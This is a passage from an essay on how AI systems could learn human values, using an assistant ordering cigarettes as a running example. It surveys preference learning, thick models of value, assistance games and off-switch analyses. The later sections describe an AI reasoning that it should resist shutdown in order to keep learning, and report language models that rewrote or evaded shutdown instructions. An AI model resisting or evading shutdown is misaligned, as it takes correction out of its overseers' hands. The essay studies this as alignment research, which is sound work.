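Mara starts with the same intuitions and considers the same two questions in both cases. If she goes over them again in the same order, she reaches the same answers as before, so the two results still differ after further thought of this kind. A designer could prevent the difference by making her compare all the intuitions at their original strengths. She would then quit in both cases. But the simulation would no longer follow Haidt's account of how people reason, and the designer would have to explain why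 a conclusion she would reach only under artificial rules is what she wants.

Yudkowsky accepts that something similar could happen on a much larger scale. If Fred came from a society that had never heard of AI, he would need years of education before he could say how to program one. The same Fred could develop into different possible Freds, who would probably write different AIs.

### Experiments on deliberation

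Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers, who might be expected to have reflected enough to resist such effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the order of hypothetical cases influenced philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study (2015), making participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effect of order. The questions were short, so the results don't show what a year of reflection would do, but they count against assuming that expertise and a little more thought are enough to prevent order effects.

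People seem better at removing inconsistencies they can see. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit it. This supports treating some violations as mistakes by the person's own standards. It helps less in Mara's case, because she could make her evenings and mornings consistent either by smoking without regret or by quitting.

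Deliberation may also give a disagreement more structure without ending it. Christian List and colleagues (2013) studied Deliberative Polls, events at which members of the public discuss policy with each other and with experts. After deliberation, people's rankings came closer to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be put in one line so that everyone likes options less the further they are from their favourite. People didn't generally agree more about which option was best.

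If this happened between Mara's moods, it could still help her assistant. The cycle in her rankings arose partly because she put the half order last in the morning. Suppose reflection persuaded her that, if she can't quit at once, cutting down is better than carrying on as before. She would then rank the half order second in the morning. Her favourite would still differ in each mood, but the half order would beat each alternative in two moods out of three, so the cycle would be gone. The polls compared different people, however, so they are only an analogy for one person's moods.

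### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people cannot rely forever on approximating the selves they would become in ideal conditions, and must also create themselves, often here and now. One reason is that "ideal conditions" can mean many things, and a person's values may come out differently under each. One designer might teach Mara statistics and another might send her to church, and both would say they had made her wiser. A designer who builds either education into the definition is already assuming a view of what makes a person wise.

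Mara could choose the procedure herself, but today's Mara may choose badly, and if an idealised Mara chooses, someone has to decide how to idealise her first. Yudkowsky tries to escape this regress by treating his definition as an initial dynamic, a starting procedure whose main task is to work out what procedure people would want instead. It only has to be good enough to do that. If a reflective Mara would rather her assistant followed her requests, for example, the initial dynamic should replace itself with one that follows them.

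The starting point can still matter. Yudkowsky recognises that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards. A procedure that gave Mara a taste for long reflection might lead her to recommend more of it, while one that made her trust her feelings might lead her to recommend a quick answer. Someone whose community prizes loyalty might want to protect their present views from further reflection. If the designers respect that wish, the procedure returns those views unchanged, but if they ignore it, they replace the person's view of reflection with their own.

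### Acting only where procedures agree

The learner could try many procedures and act only on the conclusions they share. This seems sensible if the disagreements come from arbitrary details, such as the order of the questions. Suppose seven of ten procedures lead Mara to Stop and three lead her to Smoke. With the scores from earlier, all ten rank the half order above a coin toss between the usual cigarettes and patches. Presumably, all ten would also rule out the assistant lying to her or paying double for the same pack.

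Requiring all the procedures to agree rules out some bad decisions but doesn't settle this week's order. It also lets one absurd procedure block every decision. The assistant could require a majority instead, and seven out of ten would favour patches. However, the count depends on how the designer lists the procedures. Adding five minor variations on one that ends in Smoke gives eight votes out of fifteen for Smoke, though nothing about Mara has changed. Yudkowsky jokes that a designer could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the movement of its leaves. The designer has to exclude procedures like this and also decide harder cases involving church, statistics and a month without cigarettes.

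Ordering nothing when the procedures disagree isn't neutral either, because Mara would run out of cigarettes, which is close to what Stop recommends. When nobody can yet predict what a person will choose, Yudkowsky advises keeping options open and waiting for the person to decide. The assistant could do that for a week or two by ordering half the cigarettes and some patches. If Carlsmith is right, the assistant has a further reason to wait, because there may be no fact about Mara's ideal self to discover until she has decided what kind of person to be.

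## Definitions based on reasons and norms instead of preferences

If Mara does decide what kind of person to be, she will probably weigh reasons such as her cough, her quiet half-hour on the balcony and a promise to her sister. Most of the definitions so far turn the result into a preference for one option over another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. They call the usual approach "preferentist". For a single person, it holds that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI should satisfy the person's preferences as far as it can.

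### What a preference leaves out

A preference only ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a thin concept, in contrast to thick concepts such as health, honesty or beauty, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Suppose the assistant knows that Mara prefers patches to her usual cigarettes, and a company then invents a harmless cigarette. The assistant can't infer from her preference alone whether she would want the new one. She probably would if she wants to stop smoking because of her cough, but probably wouldn't if she hates depending on anything.

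To use her reasons, the assistant would have to apply the concepts in them, which can take some work. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought it closer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling decisions in three stages:

1. Evaluate: apply each relevant concept to the options separately.
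2. Commensurate: combine the results into one ordering where the person is willing to, and leave the other pairs unranked.
3. Decide: choose an action that fits this possibly incomplete ordering.

Mara might evaluate the three orders in the same way all day, with the patches best for health and the usual cigarettes best for enjoyment. Only the second stage would change between evening and morning. That describes her conflict better than two unrelated rankings do, but a model with more stages also gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's concepts, and suggest using language models, which seem to have learnt roughly how people use evaluative words. A language model could help the assistant recognise a healthy option, but not learn how much health matters to Mara.

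They would also narrow the possibilities by assuming that people use their limited time and attention fairly sensibly. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. They think this assumption, known as resource rationality, may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. It also gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, so it would tend to favour Mara's morning remark over her evening cigarette. The assumption is also normative, and a designer who trusts behaviour could reject it.

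### Values without a common scale

Some choices involve values that a person can't measure against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, and a single utility function can't represent that judgment.

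They cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, which shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are in one person's life. They also accept that people readily trade off their values in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries. That is surely right for nearly everything in Mara's basket, but the basket also contains the cigarettes, so the assistant can't tell which choices will be hard just from knowing that the task is shopping.

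They next claim that rationality doesn't require anyone to maximise expected utility. They argue that an agent can avoid money pumps without complete preferences. For many utility functions, there is also no efficient way to make perfectly consistent choices, so even a very advanced agent might have to approximate. Expected utility theory also excludes very little behaviour, since even an agent that never does anything maximises some utility function. Finally, the theory covers how agents should pursue the preferences they have, but not which preferences are worth having.

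These arguments are good reasons to let Mara's ranking have gaps, but they don't show that preferences are the wrong basis for defining values. A set of utility functions can represent the gaps if one option ranks above another only when every function agrees, and such a set still describes preferences.

Giving the assistant itself incomplete preferences might also make it safer. If its designers give it a separate reward function for each kind of request, and it adds up its rewards over the year, it has a reason to steer Mara towards the requests that are easiest to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such a system should rank two histories against each other only if both contain the same requests at the same times. The assistant would then do its best with each request without preferring to receive one over another. But it would also have no reason to avoid influencing her by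 accident, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences at scale.

### Norms for a role

The last step in their argument replaces the target. Preferences change, vary with context and respond to social pressure, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They suggest four:

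- It doesn't presume to know what the person wants, or assume that a preference in one context holds in another.
- It recognises hard choices and helps the person make an informed decision, without claiming to know which option is best.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change in acceptable ways without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

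They leave the final standards to negotiation among everyone with a stake in the system.

They argue that developers already do something similar when training language models on human comparisons. The people who compare two answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, which may not be the one they would want for themselves. Someone who hates smoking can still recognise the clearer explanation of how to roll a cigarette.

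The assistant could use a norm to decide how to handle Mara's order without knowing what she values, including whether she really wants to stop. People might agree, for example, that a decision she made calmly about the whole week should outweigh a request she makes during a craving. However, a tobacco company and a doctor would propose different rules. Norms also change and conflict, so the instability of preferences isn't a reason to use norms instead, though people can at least revise norms through negotiation.

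The third standard also leaves the original question unanswered. The assistant can't put Mara's values ahead of her requests until it knows what her values are. It also can't allow only acceptable changes without a view on which changes are acceptable, which was the difficulty in Carroll and colleagues' stories about Bob and Diana. Role norms plausibly describe good assistance, but they still need a definition of the values that a good assistant respects.

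### Values as what people attend to

Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed a procedure for finding such values. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing, excluding merely instrumental ones. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something the person cherishes.

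Each criterion is recorded as something a person pays attention to. A value is then a set of criteria that people often use together in a certain kind of choice, where they see attending to those criteria as part of living well. This definition distinguishes between people who use the same word for different things. For example, one person who values honesty may attend to the limits of the evidence, and another to how a listener could misunderstand.

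The procedure has five steps:

1. A participant picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework behave, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
2. An interviewer built on the language model GPT-4 asks what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, or about a past choice or a person they admire.
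3. The interviewer writes the criteria on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority agrees, the researchers add a link between the two values, for that context, to a "moral graph".

One value counts as wiser than another if a person who has learnt to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with further concerns.

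The researchers tried this with a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 links, with one small cycle that the researchers ignored. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value was placed fairly.

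The researchers used PageRank to find the leading values. This algorithm for ranking web pages gives a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it. Suppose people judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A. A and D each have one direct vote, but with the usual settings PageRank gives D a score of 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18, because D's vote comes from A, which has a vote of its own. On the abortion question, the value that women with relevant experience named most often rose in the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman take this as a sign that the method can bring out expertise, though the evidence is limited to one value on one question.

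The judgements of wisdom are the weakest part. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing another group the same change in reverse would be a good test of this. The approval figures show that people liked their cards, but not that they use them to make choices.

Participants also endorsed values from other people's questions about as often as values from their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time). The researchers see this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but the result is hard to interpret because the software had picked cards similar to each participant's own, and people may approve of any card that sounds kind.

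In Mara's case, the interviewer might find that in the evening she attends to moments when nobody needs anything from her, and in the morning to chances to act on her own decisions. If she attends only to relief from the craving, smoking might produce no card. If she then judged "rest I don't have to recover from" to be wiser than both values, the assistant could look for evenings that fit this description without having to weigh the two against each other. But she might judge differently after dinner. If no third value satisfied her, the graph would make no recommendation, as happened with about 4 per cent of the conflicts in the study.

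The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. They suggest having raters score how well each answer fits the leading value for its context, or training a reward model on pairs of answers ordered by the graph. Either method would produce scores or comparisons much like those in ordinary preference learning, though an auditor could trace them back to a stated value.

### Thick models of value

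Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, use the term "thick models of value" for a broad class of approaches that includes this one. They want models that can tell values from addictions and passing fads, represent shared norms, and guide decisions in new situations. They don't offer a single formula. A thick model works more like a grammar, limiting what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They describe four kinds of limit:

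- Subject or format: the model accepts only certain kinds of criteria, such as those that aren't merely instrumental.
- Connection with practice: a norm must be one that a community actually follows or accepts, and a value must come from facing moral situations or have served to justify actions.
- Fitness: a value must remain beneficial from many standpoints, as honesty does for different people at different times.
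- Improvement: a new value must correct an error or omission in an old one, or reconcile two that conflict. Respect for the person one is talking to, for example, can explain when honesty should give way to tact.

These limits can conflict in Mara's case. Her wish to stop smoking seems good when judged in the morning, and probably also when judged next year, so the fitness test supports it. But if she and her neighbour smoke together every evening as a form of hospitality, the connection with practice supports an occasional cigarette. The four limits don't include a rule for resolving such conflicts, and they don't supply the probabilities that Dewey's formula needs.

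Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from tastes, but a shopping assistant for Mara has to know that she likes dark chocolate. It would need a record of her preferences alongside any thick model of her values. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from formal definitions. It reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. The reviewers searched for papers that cited four influential studies, including Christiano and colleagues' video-clip study. This sample probably contains a lot of preference learning, so the percentages may not hold for research on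 values in general.

Smart and colleagues argue that values get their meaning from particular social and cultural circumstances, and that alignment researchers should learn from anthropologists. An observer might find out, for instance, whether Mara's neighbours consider it rude to refuse a cigarette. The paper doesn't propose a format in which a learner could store such findings. Its annotators agreed only 52.8 per cent of the time on whether a paper's account of value was thin or thick. Classifying papers is a different task from classifying a person's values, but a machine would need a clearer criterion.

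| Approach | Data | What it ranks | How it makes trade-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Choices, the meanings of evaluative words, and judgements about good assistance | Options, first by each concept and then overall where possible | As the person does; otherwise the person decides |
| Klingefjord | Interviews and judgements about stories | Values within a context | By finding a wiser value that balances the others |
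| Edelman and colleagues | Varies; can include interviews, practices and reasons | Values or norms, by whether one improves on another | By giving reasons for putting one first; no general rule |
| Smart and colleagues | Studies of people in their social setting | Not specified | Not specified |

### Preferences over richer outcomes

A defender of preferences can accept much of this criticism and reply that reasons and norms belong in the description of the outcomes. Smoking after promising her sister to stop is a different outcome for Mara from smoking without having promised anything. A utility function could score both:

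U = 4 × enjoyment + 3 × health + 5 × promise kept

Suppose the usual cigarettes score 1 for enjoyment and 0 for health, the half order 0.8 and 0.4, and the patches 0 and 1. Without the promise, the weighted totals are 4, 4.4 and 3, so the half order ranks first. If Mara has promised to stop and only the patches keep the promise, their total rises to 8 and they rank first. The norm of keeping promises has changed the decision, but the assistant is still maximising a utility function. If Mara can't compare her sister's trust with her own enjoyment, several utility functions together can represent the missing comparison.

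This reply is largely right about what preferences can represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that a utility function over whole histories can capture much more than a reward on single steps. Edelman and colleagues accept that economists can model both concern for others and preferences about preferences.

But this reply leaves open how a learner would choose the features. Mara may care about the promise because her sister is relying on it, or because she dreads being scolded. If her sister releases her from it but would still scold her, only the second reason remains. A designer could add features for both reasons, but would first have to know that they mattered. Edelman and colleagues point out that a learner can't ask about every comparison, so it needs some theory of values to decide which ones to ask about. Adding features also makes it easier to fit any behaviour.

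Social practices present a similar problem. Edelman and colleagues observe that audiences express appreciation by applauding. A utility function that gives Mara points for clapping predicts what she does at concerts, but it would mislead an assistant advising her in a place where people show appreciation by staying silent.

The defender also has to say which preferences count. Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences themselves don't determine when to exclude a choice because the person was addicted or badly informed. Thick models also require this judgement, but they build it into the definition of a value, where people can see it and object.

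Reasons don't supply the weights either. Mara can explain why the promise matters to her and still not know how many pleasant evenings it outweighs. An assistant that follows role norms would then ask her to decide, while an assistant with several utility functions would leave the orders unranked. Until she answers, neither assistant has a reason to prefer one order to the other.

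## Whether an incomplete definition is enough

If nothing the assistant knows about Mara favours one order over another, it can ask her. Some researchers hope that asking makes a finished definition of values unnecessary. They think a learner that knows it is uncertain will keep consulting the person, so it can start with a rough idea of what she wants and correct it along the way.

### When asking beats acting

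*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the person knows. The robot learns what the person wants without adopting the same desires. If it learns that Mara wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

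Because both players gain when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth a total of 50 to her.

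*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person veto it. Suppose Mara's assistant is deciding whether to replace her usual order with patches. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the change is worth 5 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −5.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1.
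- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, if she always answers correctly.

Asking is better than acting by 2, the expected loss that her veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

The result changes if Mara makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 3 − 5e, which is better than acting without asking only when e is below 0.4. An assistant that was 95 per cent sure she would benefit would ask only if e were below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the assistant asks only if it thinks Mara is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess. Not asking is sometimes sensible, as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't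 offer the toddler an off switch.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, the advantage of asking is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the mean of the belief and σ² its variance. The slope is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as it becomes more valuable to her. A correction is an answer that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections carry information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. But designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, robots that were more uncertain than their evidence justified asked more readily but were less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from.

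### An answer is also evidence

These calculations assume that the assistant knows how Mara's answer depends on her values. The designer who trusts behaviour assumed her morning remark was equally likely under Smoke and Stop. If the assistant treats a morning veto the same way, it learns nothing from the veto and has no reason to wait for one before buying cigarettes. The other designer's assistant has no reason to wait for her approval in the evening. Asking therefore doesn't settle the designers' disagreement, because each assistant learns only from the answers its designer already trusted. The assistance game also assumes that the person has a fixed parameter describing her values and knows it, but Mara may not have one.

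Other proofs depend on similarly strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an agent of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes in its example that both players know the robot's starting probabilities and acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice.

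*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage one error can do. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case applies. One system in ten has a sign error that makes it score the −50 as 54. This system always prefers the risky action, which it scores as either 2 or 54, and nothing the person says about the case can change its choice. A loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5 per cent of all runs, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other runs are worth at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9 to the average, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

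A stop button doesn't help if the faulty system decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can get a reward of 1 when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the system can find a way around the button. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correct system shut down unnecessarily. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that total. Carey would prefer safety to depend on one small, verified component rather than on getting the entire prior and reward function right.

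### When there is nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the person stops providing evidence, the robot's best policy is to maximise reward according to its average estimate. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a capable AI would plan for this moment.

Suppose an AI has three equally probable theories of what people want, and the best outcome under each is worthless under the other two. If it acts on a guess, it can expect a third of the best possible result. If people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves, they achieve 60 per cent, so the AI prefers being switched off to guessing. But it would most prefer to resist being switched off, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then achieve 95 per cent.

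This is harmless if one of the theories is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. The AI asks people for their favourite colour and, once they answer, has no reason to obey them about anything else.

The AI defers to people because it expects them to pursue the right goal after switching it off. That means it expects their actions to depend on the right goal, so watching those actions would reveal the goal. If designers tried to keep the AI deferential by making it believe that it can't learn any more from watching people, they would remove its reason to defer.

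Defenders of assistance games reply that if the AI wrongly resists being switched off, the fault lies in its starting assumptions, not in updating. If it gave the true values some initial probability and reasoned correctly, it would resist only when switching it off would in fact make things worse. This seems right, but designers still have to supply candidate values and a rule for interpreting evidence that eventually lead the AI to the right answer, which is most of what a definition of values was supposed to provide.

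Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on assistance games, told Astral Codex Ten that finding a method for learning values is still progress. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct, instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, but said that this doesn't make an AI with the wrong rule any easier to switch off. Russell's comparison also leaves out the fact that human values have no agreed definition like the one that lets a programmer prove a square-root algorithm correct.

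Christiano accepts that uncertainty doesn't avoid the basic difficulty of value learning, but thinks uncertainty could still be useful if an AI is still far from having learnt everything it can. As he understands Russell's view, cognitive science might advance quickly enough for the best available account of human values to be good enough at each stage.

Designers can also build in deference separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for a correctable agent across a broad class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. It proposes ranking several objectives in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give a shutdown instruction priority over any amount of success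 at the task. Mara could then cancel an order even if the assistant was sure she would regret it. The assistant's designers would still have to define what counts as an instruction and what counts as obeying it, but that is a smaller job than defining Mara's values.

### Learning less

A learner can also aim for less than a complete account of human values. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), Christiano distinguishes learning values that could be used to judge any possible future from learning the more limited goals a person is pursuing now. These include instrumental goals, such as understanding their situation and keeping control of the AI.

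In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano explains why the ambitious version is difficult. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he supposes that we already know what a person would do in every situation. He also assumes unlimited computing power and asks only for a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Imitating the person would then be easy, but doing better than the person would still require knowing which actions are mistakes. He therefore doesn't expect more data or better algorithms to solve the problem without a good model of human error.

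A narrow version of Mara's assistant would buy what she put in the basket, warn her about price rises and let her change the order until a deadline. It wouldn't need to decide between Smoke and Stop. But if she adds cigarettes every evening and removes them every morning, a deadline at noon gives her no cigarettes and a deadline at midnight gives her the usual pack. Whoever chooses the deadline therefore favours one of her two wishes, though Mara can at least see the rule and ask for a different one.

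Armstrong thinks that several aims that seem narrower, including building an AI that accepts correction or one that has little impact on the world, still require a simplified account of human preferences. For example, an assistant that must not manipulate Mara needs some way to tell manipulation from useful advice.

### Models that can already judge

Language models have learnt a great deal about human values without a formal definition of them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this was evidence against earlier warnings that human values would be hard to specify. GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations much as people do, and anyone could ask it to. Barnett didn't claim that an AI with this ability would act on its judgements.

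Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people want. He thinks the hard part is getting human values into the AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions is much easier. Barnett answered that a judge people can consult and build into other systems is more valuable than knowledge hidden inside an AI.

Barnett is right that such a judge is useful, because an engineer no longer has to write down why Mara wouldn't want a scorpion in her bedroom. But a model trained on people's judgements is most reliable where people agree, and people disagree about whether Mara's evenings or her mornings express what she wants. If the model picks the mornings, its accuracy on easier questions doesn't show that it is right about this one.

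There is also evidence that a model can know what people have asked for and still not do it. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes rewrote or evaded the shutdown instruction and carried on. Most models resisted more often when the researchers put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritize over a user's message. The experiment tested whether models obey an instruction, not whether they know people's values, and some models may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. Even so, the results are a reason to test what models do separately from what they say people want.

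### Constitutions and specifications

Without a complete definition of human values, developers now publish documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement than on strict rules. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, without specially defining them. To be helpful, the model should consider a person's immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards, wellbeing and right to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on who gives an instruction. It ranks the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' instructions.

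The constitution says that if a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who chooses it, the model should generally lean towards respecting that choice, which suggests placing Mara's order for cigarettes. But it also says that people should rely on the model only in ways they would endorse on reflection, and Mara might well not endorse relying on an assistant that makes it easier for her to smoke. The phrase "on reflection" raises the same problems as any definition based on idealised preferences.

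These documents are closer to the role norms proposed by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues than to a definition of values. People can read and criticise the documents and rewrite passages that work badly, so gaps matter less than they would in a goal that a system pursued without supervision. That advantage depends on the models following the documents and on the developers remaining able to correct the models.

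### How much error is tolerable

Armstrong argues that even a rough synthesis of a person's preferences would avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI considered ending all meaningful human contact because relationships sometimes cause pain. Anyone can see that most people's preferences oppose total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. Similarly, if badly combined preferences about pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, a strong preference against doing so would move the synthesis away from that outcome.

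A reader objected that the AI's intelligence can't help if a separate procedure produces the utility function and hands it over. Armstrong answered that the AI would treat the ideal synthesis as its target and its own function as an approximation. Such an AI could correct its mistakes, but only if the ideal synthesis was a good definition.

The opposing view is that human value is "fragile", a term Yudkowsky introduced in 2009. One of his examples is an AI that has nearly all human values but lacks a dislike of boredom. It might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated for ever.

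Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, formalise this idea and prove theorems about it. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to people's, then let it optimise the world with increasing power. The value function is catastrophic if, in the limit, every method of optimising it drives expected human value to its minimum.

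In the first model, the world has finitely many states, and the test limits the share of states that the agent scores differently from people. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic function can pass whenever the test allows even one state to differ. A railway junction with two switches illustrates this.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
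| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent scores three of the four states correctly, but it gives the crash the highest score. The harm this does depends on how hard the agent optimises. Suppose all four states start out equally likely, and optimisation multiplies the probability of each by exp(k × the agent's score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average value to people is 0.5 when k is 0, about 0.26 when k is 10 and less than 0.01 when k is 50. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and a single wrong score could still be enough to cause this kind of harm.

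The second model has continuous value functions, each of which reaches both 0 and 1. An agent's value function passes the test if, with high probability, its scores are within a small tolerance of people's. Some catastrophic function will pass however strict the test is. Cross and colleagues construct one, roughly, by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the state people like least. Random tests will almost never hit the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

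These theorems prove that catastrophic functions exist, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Unlike their agent, which pursues the function it has, Armstrong's AI could recognise a spike as an error in its approximation.

The results are a good reason to limit optimisation, whatever definition is used. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, agents that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of their options. If one option in a million has a spike and the agent picks at random from the top 1 per cent, it picks that option once in 10,000 times, whereas an agent that always took the highest score would pick it every time.

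Their third model is the closest to Mara's case. The agent cares about everything people care about, and more of each thing is always better, but it may make different trade-offs than people would. If the possible outcomes are bounded, the worst outcome such an agent can be built to seek is the one people like least on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

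Mara's three orders are all on this frontier, because switching from any one to another loses some health or some enjoyment. With weights of 6 for enjoyment and 5 for health, they scored 6, 6.8 and 5. An assistant that cares about both but weighs them wrongly can do no worse than 5, even if the shop also sells things that are bad for her and she wouldn't enjoy. Now suppose a more capable assistant could also get her a drug that was slightly more enjoyable than cigarettes, at 1.05, but ruined her health, at −10. The drug would be on the frontier too, because nothing else is as enjoyable, and it would score 6.3 − 50 = −43.7. The same error in the weights could then lower Mara's score by more than 50, compared with at most 1.8 when the assistant can only choose between the three orders.
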